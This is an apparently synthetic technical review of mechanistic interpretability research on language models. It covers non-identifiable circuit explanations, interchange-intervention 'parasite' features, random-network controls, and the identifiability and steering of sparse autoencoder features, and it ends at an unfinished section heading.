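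Earlier researchers could not find a carry variable in Llama using rotations alone. Sutter and colleagues allowed the rotation to be followed by any invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. With these maps, patching had the predicted effect across layers, most strongly in layer 20. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Llama stores a carry variable in a form that rotations miss.

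But the researchers also trained new maps to make the same carry information change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. For the amount 7, the patch above should change 91 to 84. Each of the nine maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one does not add 7 to a sum, so success with 10 is not good evidence for a carry variable either.

They also removed the two-dimensional plane that the original map had found, and measured how well Llama could still add.

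| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 99.1% |
| Plane found by the map removed | 98.8% |
| Random planes removed (10 trials) | 99.12% on average, ± 0.13 |

Two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time. If Llama relied on this plane to track carries, removing it should have spoiled far more than 0.3% of the sums. The drop is a little larger than the variation among random planes, so the plane may contribute slightly. Other parts of the model could also have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

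The result looks quite different from that of Feucht and colleagues, who ablated 28 neurons in the same model and found that it then got most plain sums wrong. Ablation supports their account of how Llama adds, but it doesn't support the carry variable.

### Spotting a parasite

Checking for unnatural activations would not detect the gender parasite. Patching p from the woman into the man gives g = 1 and n = 1, the same values as for "The women next to the counter". This state occurs in ordinary runs of the model, but not on the sentence that the researcher patched.

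A map can also pass a test on unfamiliar words without describing how the model works. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map so that the topic of the review, entertainment or food, would control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, patching between topics made the target answer 37 times more probable relative to the other one, on average. The map captured a real regularity in the activations, since the model does separate the two topics, but there is no reason to expect the model to use the topic when it classifies a review's sentiment.

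This weakens the case for generalisation as the remedy. Unfamiliar names exposed the maps fitted to an untrained model, but unfamiliar words did not expose this parasite. Testing whether a map still works on new inputs is different from testing whether the proposed algorithm predicts what the unpatched model will do. The topic rule fails the second test on any unfavourable film review, while the carry algorithm passes it because it is a correct way to add.

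The geometry of the activations is more revealing. Sutter and colleagues could plot the whole plane because their maps changed only two dimensions in an unusual way. They moved the activations from randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed at each one.

The number of a verb's subject is a genuine feature. Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region where the model favours singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the region where it favours plural verbs, so moving from one group to the other changed the output. For the gender and carry features, both groups lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated the groups was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

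The table for the gender example has the same pattern. The man and the woman differ in g, but n is −1 for both. If we patch both coordinates, p and q, the man's activations become identical to the woman's and the model still writes "is". The effect appears only when we patch p and keep the old q. In a case like this, a researcher can compare the effect of patching one coordinate with that of patching the whole plane.

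Parasite features combine causally independent directions. Perpendicular directions are a warning sign of this, but they aren't required. Sutter and colleagues say that causal independence is hard to define in a neural network, and they offer two conditions, either of which they think is usually sufficient. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated things in the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along one direction does not shift the threshold on the other. Carrying and adding ten are related, so the carry case doesn't meet the first condition, and the verdict depends on the plot, the ablation and the nine other amounts. Even if the verdict is right, Llama might have a carry variable in a non-linear form that none of these maps could find.

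## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

Even with sensible limits on the maps, several explanations of one network may pass the same tests. Statisticians call an unknown quantity *identifiable* if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. The weights of the earlier network that computes 6x with two weights are not identifiable from its outputs, because any pair whose product is 6 gives the same outputs. These pairs form an *equivalence class*, a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. Measuring the network's intermediate value on one nonzero input would leave only one possible pair.

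An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard, apart from harmless differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. If several meet the standard, a researcher who reports just one has made an arbitrary choice.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

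They tried two strategies that researchers also use on large models. The circuit-first strategy is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each unit. The algorithm-first strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for units that carry out its steps. For this strategy, they required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

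The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 ways of matching their steps to units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the units. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not make the explanation unique. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

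### Two explanations that conflict

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of these interpretations differ on the two units in the circuit's first hidden layer. The reported thresholds imply that each unit has three activation levels, depending on how many inputs are 1. Interpreting such a unit as a logic gate requires placing a threshold in one of the two gaps between levels.

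| Input | Activation of either unit | Read as NAND ("not both") | Read as NOR ("neither") |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | high | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | middle | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | low | 0 | 0 |

One explanation treats the first unit as NAND and the second as NOR, and the other does the reverse. In both, the network computes XOR by outputting 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. But for the input (1, 0), the two explanations assign opposite values to each unit.

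A patch could help choose between them. Suppose we copy the first unit's activation from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 0). If the unit is NAND, its value stays at 1 and the output should stay at 0. If it is NOR, its value drops to 0 while the other unit stays at 1, so the output should change to 1. The circuit-first search kept both explanations because it judged them by activations on ordinary inputs.

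Both explanations may be wrong. Each unit may instead track how many inputs are 1, with later layers using all three levels. The search could not find this explanation because it allowed only the values 0 and 1, so some of the conflict comes from treating a graded quantity as the output of a logic gate.

The counts also overstate how many explanations meaningfully differ. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds. Interpretations with the same thresholds give every unit the same value on every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur.

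Requiring explanations to succeed under patching leaves fewer candidates, but still more than one. In the same network, the algorithm-first search tried 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect matches for four, with 12 placements in total. One of the four is "at least one input is 1, but not both", and its "at least one" step gets a perfect score when placed in either of two hidden units.

### Rivals, realisations and levels

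These explanations are rivals because they concern the same behaviour of the same network at the same level of detail. Having many explanations would be less troubling if they concerned different networks or levels of detail.

Philosophers call it *multiple realisation* when different systems carry out the same computation, like Marr's cash register and the child with a pencil. If we swap the positions of the two hidden units in the small network that computes absolute differences, the new network carries out the same algorithm. The one-unit network, however, computes the same function by a different algorithm.

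In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell such cases apart without interpreting either network. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To test this, they create variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter to the task, and check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer.

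They tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Four algorithms sort the list and two rely on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

On identifying indirect objects, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The hand-written algorithms are better evidence for the method because the right answer is known for them. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm.

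Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva point out that at the most abstract level, where an interpretation covers only inputs and outputs, any two networks that solve the same task share an interpretation. At the most detailed level, they share one only if their weights are identical. Descriptions of a network at different levels can all be correct at once, as with Marr's three levels.

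Two circuits can also both be correct if they cover different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and notes that a faithful circuit can combine several of these mechanisms.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of connections that let GPT-2 identify indirect objects with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

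Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both solved the task perfectly. They share 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches for such circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active during normal operation, unlike dormant backups, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. Removing the first circuit lowers accuracy to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. Either the second circuit depends on the connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it. Each circuit can do the task alone, but this does not show that the working model contains two independent pathways.

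Researchers disagree about how much such differences in structure matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying an earlier sequence. They used the same method each time but varied how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, yet each largely worked on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that their method picks from a set of interchangeable circuits.

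In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than it would by chance, so they were not interchangeable.

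These results are compatible because Mahale varied the ablation, the measure of success and the permitted size, and changing any of these changes what counts as a good circuit. Much of the disagreement is therefore between answers to different questions and is not strictly a failure of identifiability. Size has a large effect. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about location, compared with 38% for random circuits.

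A model's confidence may matter too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose correct answer is "Scar". When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the main character, the answer changed to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question, in three small language models.

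The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this difference is only suggestive. But it makes sense that many different small changes can switch the model's answer when its preference is weak.

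### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain areas that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many would come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. A revised version separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

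1. The result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings (estimation error).
2. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly (misspecification).
3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well (non-identifiability).
4. The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for instance by treating a successful probe as proof that a network computes a property.

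More data can reduce estimation error, but it cannot fix non-identifiability, which has two main sources. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, many different probes may fit the same labels. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several working pathways. Researchers then need more varied interventions.

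The paper recommends applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights, to guard against explanations that have nothing to do with what the network has learned. If r of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1). If none of 100 copies scores as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tried this on probes that use BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of this information, and random layers pass it on. The comparison therefore measures what training added, and a poor result does not mean the information is absent.

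Comparing a trained network with random, untrained ones is less useful for choosing between rival explanations. The two readings of the XOR units, as NAND and as NOR, both describe a network that has learned the task, so we could not use the comparison to determine which is right.

### Testing the circuit hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had earlier developed statistical tests for individual circuits. Three of them are strict:

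- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The researchers allowed a share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

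They tested two circuits compiled from hand-written programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated patterns | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Identifying indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
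| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits at the bottom come from GPT-2 small, and the other discovered circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the first if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than the random circuits do. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A circuit passes the second if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. So the circuits matter to their tasks, but they fall short of the ideal of a small, self-contained part that performs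 the whole task.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is fairly weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant difference. The researchers did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

A circuit's failure to be both minimal and complete may also have more to do with the network than with the choice of circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, which feed an OR gate. A circuit with only A is minimal but incomplete, because B can still do the task when A is removed. A circuit with both units is complete, but it isn't minimal because either unit could be removed without changing the output. No circuit in this network can meet both criteria, and backup pathways create the same difficulty in real models.

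### Realists, pluralists and pragmatists

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, so they take rival explanations as a sign that the evidence is incomplete. But they cannot always use simplicity to choose between rivals. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any choice between the two explanations would be arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that more than one explanation remained when they chose the sparsest circuit.

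Pluralists accept several explanations because people have different purposes and simplify in different ways. This works well for descriptions at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the kind of simplification fixed. A pluralist can still cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The NAND and NOR readings, however, predict different results for a patch.

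Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it helps people predict or control. The dead salmon paper takes this view, but asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. Once they make these choices, it is a matter of fact which explanation is best, although two or more may tie for best.

This position is sensible, but it does not solve the realist's problem. Two explanations may be equally useful for every question asked so far but differ on the next one. For example, anyone who wants to predict the effect of patching an XOR unit, realist or not, needs to know whether the unit behaves like NAND or NOR.

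### What more interventions could settle

The example with two copying units shows how interventions can remove a tie. Each column on the right gives the prediction of a circuit that keeps only the named units.

| Experiment | Network's output | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
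| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits are equally good. Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. More generally, if some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so.

In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations, and there are far too many combinations to test. Even testing every combination would leave some choices open. For example, the small network that computes absolute differences can be described by its two hidden units or by their sum and difference, and both descriptions predict the same results.

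Testing with more interventions also tends to favour more complete explanations. In the example above, the only circuit that passes all the tests contains every unit in the network. Anyone who wants a smaller explanation has to accept errors on some questions and decide which questions matter least.

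## Whether sparse features are the network's causal variables

When several descriptions of a network fit the same evidence, researchers often prefer a sparse one, in which only a few elements are active at a time. Many expect these elements to be the network's real working parts and use sparse autoencoders to find them. Calling the elements causal variables makes the further claim that later layers use them.

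### Four kinds of sparsity

Researchers use the word "sparse" for four different properties:

1. Few features are active on any one input.
2. Few of the network's weights are nonzero.
3. The causal graph has few arrows, so each variable has few direct causes.
4. Few of the causal model's functions change when the situation changes. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this usually holds if the variables are the right ones.

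None of these properties guarantees another. In the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, at most one hidden unit is active at a time, but all six weights are nonzero and the graph has every possible arrow between layers. The AND network with rotated hidden units has four nonzero weights in its first layer. Rotating them back makes each coordinate depend on only one input, so that part of the graph has two arrows instead of four.

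Whether a change is sparse also depends on the coordinates. If we double the weights into h1 in the small network, one function changes when we describe the network with h1 and h2, but both change when we describe it with their sum and difference.

Sparse autoencoders look for the first kind of sparsity, while some researchers train whole models to have the second.

### From superposition to causal variables

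The case for sparse features starts from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the simplest case, a layer stores two features, with strengths x1 and x2, as the single number h = x1 − x2. Two later units recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These are the same as the small network's hidden units.

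If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the units correctly output 0.8 and 0. If the second is also present, with strength 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the units output 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they occur together on only 0.25% of inputs, so the network represents an additional feature with few errors.

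In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) reproduced the effect in models that had to store 40 features in 20 dimensions. When each feature was absent from 30% of inputs, 74% of the features shared dimensions. When each was absent from 80% or more, none had a dimension to itself.

The argument from sparse activity to causal variables then has four premises:

1. The network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.
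2. Only a few of these features are active on any one input.
3. The directions that describe the activations most sparsely are therefore these features.
4. These features are the variables that later layers use.

If all four premises hold, the features in a good sparse description are the network's causal variables. Another of Bal's toy models gives some support to the fourth premise. The model had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and errors on some features counted more than others. It dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. A large network that is short of dimensions may likewise keep mostly the features it uses. However, the third premise holds only under certain conditions, and the fourth is a causal claim.

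### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary item, a direction in activation space, and z gives the strength of each item. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

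‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. As Barez and colleagues note, the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, some of it from neuroscience.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If an item's correct strength is 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the coefficient is 0.9. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero.

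Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which directions an autoencoder learns. On the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 4), the small network's hidden activations are (2, 0) and (0, 3). Suppose an autoencoder has two dictionary vectors of length 1 and can use negative coefficients, which keeps the example simple.

| Dictionary items | Code for (2, 0) | Code for (0, 3) | Error | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
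| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.12, −2.12 | 0 | 7.07 |

Every other perpendicular pair also reconstructs the activations perfectly. Rotating the first pair by an angle θ multiplies the total activity by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is smallest when the items lie along the units' axes. The sparsest pair is therefore h1 and h2, up to order and sign.

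A sparsity objective favors the dictionary items (1, 0) and (0, 1) when the two units are never active together. Suppose instead that feature b occurs only with feature a, while a can also occur alone. The activations are then (1, 0) for a alone and (1, 1) for both. Representing (1, 1) with the items (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes two active items and a total activity of 2. Replacing (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) reduces this to one active item and a total activity of 1.41.

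The sparser dictionary has one item for "a without b" and another for "a with b". If later layers use a and b separately, these items are the wrong variables. Ablating the first item would leave a in place whenever b is present. David Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in language models, where an item that seems to stand for a concept fails to activate on some inputs that plainly contain the concept. They called it feature absorption.

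### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary, and two different codes, z and z′, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, give the same activations. Their difference then has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, and the decoder maps it to zero. This can't happen if every set of 2k dictionary items is linearly independent, meaning no item in the set is a weighted sum of the others. This is the classical condition for a unique sparse code.

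Noisy data require a stricter version, the restricted isometry property. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary and δ is small. Decoding any sufficiently sparse code must roughly preserve its length.

A dictionary with the four items (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) fails the condition for k = 2. The activations (3, 3) equal three times the first item plus three times the second, and also the third item plus the fourth. Both codes have two active items, so the number of active items doesn't distinguish them. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that codes can be ambiguous even when every training run finds the same dictionary.

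Language models may violate the condition for several reasons. Ordinary autoencoders can't use negative coefficients, so their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite items, and two exactly opposite items add up to zero. Items for related concepts may be almost parallel. Activations are not exact sums of a few items, and the larger the error we tolerate, the more codes fit. Nobody can check the condition directly, because with 4,096 items and k = 40, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 items to examine.

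In practice, researchers have to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, which requires features to occur in varied combinations. Nelson and colleagues assume, for example, that for each feature, some pair of inputs has that active feature and no other in common. The features a and b violate this assumption because any two inputs that share b also share a.

### Recovering variables from sparse changes

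Even an ideal method can't recover the features' order or scale. A method recovers features *up to reordering and rescaling* if each coefficient it finds is a nonzero constant times exactly one true feature, and every feature appears once. For example, (h2, 2h1) recovers (h1, h2) in this sense, but (h1 + h2, h1 − h2) does not. If all dictionary items have length 1, only their order and signs remain undetermined.

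Causal representation learning tries to recover causal variables in this sense from data. Joshi and colleagues explain that the field assumes underlying variables produce the observations through an unknown function. Researchers cannot recover these variables from observations alone without further assumptions, so they typically use data collected under several interventions on the variables.

Sparse shift autoencoders apply this idea to language models. They train on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and learn a representation in which few coordinates change within each pair. In the rotated AND network, changing only x1 from 0 to 1 moves the hidden activations by (0.94, 0.34), and changing only x2 moves them by (−0.34, 0.94), so pairs that differ in one input give that input's direction. If both inputs always change together, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the only shift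 is (0.60, 1.28) and the two directions can't be separated. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about texts in which sentiment and topic always change together.

This approach assumes less about the features than ordinary sparse autoencoders do, because a concept can be present in every text as long as it sometimes changes without the other concepts changing. It recovers the concepts that vary between the texts, but it is still an open question whether the network uses them to produce its answers.

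### What training finds

An autoencoder may fail to find a unique sparse description even when one exists. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

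When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another popular design recovered 3 of the 3,200, despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. They found mainly the most common features. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost always satisfy the classical condition for k = 20, so most of this failure must come from training rather than from ambiguity in the codes.

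Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can train an autoencoder twice and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues did this on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 items with 40 active at a time. They paired each item in one dictionary with a similar item in the other. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.81. The overlap between the active items, measured as the number shared divided by the number active in either code, was 0.40, so only about 23 of the 40 active items matched.

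They then allowed the autoencoder to use negative coefficients, added a penalty on dictionaries that violate the restricted isometry property for codes seen in the data, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table shows results as these three changes are added one at a time.

| Autoencoder | Similarity, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
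|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty too | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder too | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full method is almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but the features in that data could have negative strengths, which put the TopK autoencoder it was meant to improve on at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the full method is less stable than the TopK autoencoder, and allowing negative coefficients without the method's other changes works best.

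Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders agree almost exactly, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are low, their dictionaries approximately satisfy the restricted isometry property on observed codes, and the codes are varied enough. When they later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found their original assumption about variety too weak and strengthened it.

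Stability between runs is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be the network's own. In the example with a and b, every run could produce the same two items, "a without b" and "a with b", even though these aren't what later layers read.

### Sparse features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature is active, then used that explanation to judge whether the researchers had marked the right words in new texts.

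In many settings, the explanations for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones. The main exception was the smallest models, where random weights gave lower scores. As a control, the researchers took a trained model and replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, with fresh random numbers. Scores then fell to near chance.

One reason sparse autoencoders find features even in random networks may be that language is already sparse. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z is a sparse code for the words. If a random layer multiplies them by a matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z, which has a new dictionary but the same code z. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and also found signs that random layers with nonlinear functions can make activations look sparser. If the sparsity comes from the language, the autoencoder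 finds real features, but they are features of the text that the network has merely passed on.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few specific words, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had good explanations. They therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found what a trained model has learned, not that the autoencoders have missed it.

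Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Using activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or had every dictionary item kept close to its random starting direction. The randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. For detecting concepts with single items, the randomised versions scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. On a test of editing specific facts, which involves intervening on the model, the randomised versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

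An item kept close to its starting direction can still learn a great deal. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Even so, the editing result means that to show training found the right dictionary, a researcher needs both a successful intervention and evidence that a partly random dictionary does worse.

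### Steering with sparse features

If sparse features were the variables a model uses, setting them should be a good way to control it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer.

In the detection test, each method had to tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any one scores 0 overall.

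| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, items chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows matter most for causal claims. Choosing features that track the concept better raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The probe likewise tracked concepts better than it controlled them. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the autoencoders' poor results to the labels, which another language model had written.

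Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to this study by labelling items with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They used two layers of Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 131,000 items, and kept the 50 best matches between items and tags. On several sites, steering with these items scored close to the fine-tuning baseline in AxBench but below prompting. They also chose a steering strength for each item, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Wu and colleagues had already done this for each concept.

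Their selection included a filter for features likely to affect the output. Removing this filter made little difference, so features chosen only because they tracked a tag often had the matching effect on the model. This is better evidence for sparse features than AxBench provided, but it covers only a small group of the best-matched features, not typical ones. Changing the autoencoder's sparsity also made little difference, which is surprising if sparsity is what makes a feature causal.

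### Features to read and features to steer

Even a dictionary item that points in exactly the right direction may be useful only for reading a feature or only for steering it. Bal distinguishes items that activate when the feature is present, which are useful for reading, from items that change the feature when researchers set them, which are useful for steering.

In the example of two features stored as h = x1 − x2, an autoencoder item can steer a feature that it can't detect. Suppose the autoencoder has one item, pointing in the positive direction, with the coefficient z = ReLU(h). If only the second feature is present, with strength 0.5, then h is −0.5 and z is 0. A monitor based on z would therefore miss the feature, and ablating the item would change nothing, even though the item lies exactly along the second feature's line. But if a researcher sets z to −0.5, the decoder produces h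 = −0.5 and the later unit ReLU(−h) outputs 0.5, the strength of the second feature.

In Bal's toy model, a well-trained autoencoder had a closely matching item for each of the 22 features the model represented. Two of these items never activated when the matching feature was the only one present. Steering one of these two in the negative direction affected its matching feature 310 times as much as it affected the other features on average.

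Bal regards this as a structural problem that better training can't remove. That seems too strong, because a second item pointing the other way would solve it, and the autoencoder had 128 items for 8 dimensions. Bal matched each feature to its closest item regardless of sign, so another item may have been detecting it. Allowing negative coefficients, as Nelson and colleagues did, would also let the single item represent both directions, but it would treat two separate features as opposite values of one feature.

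Bal's results come from one training run of a toy model. A trial on GPT-2 small found acceptable matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, one of which never activated, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

### What sparsity shows without an intervention

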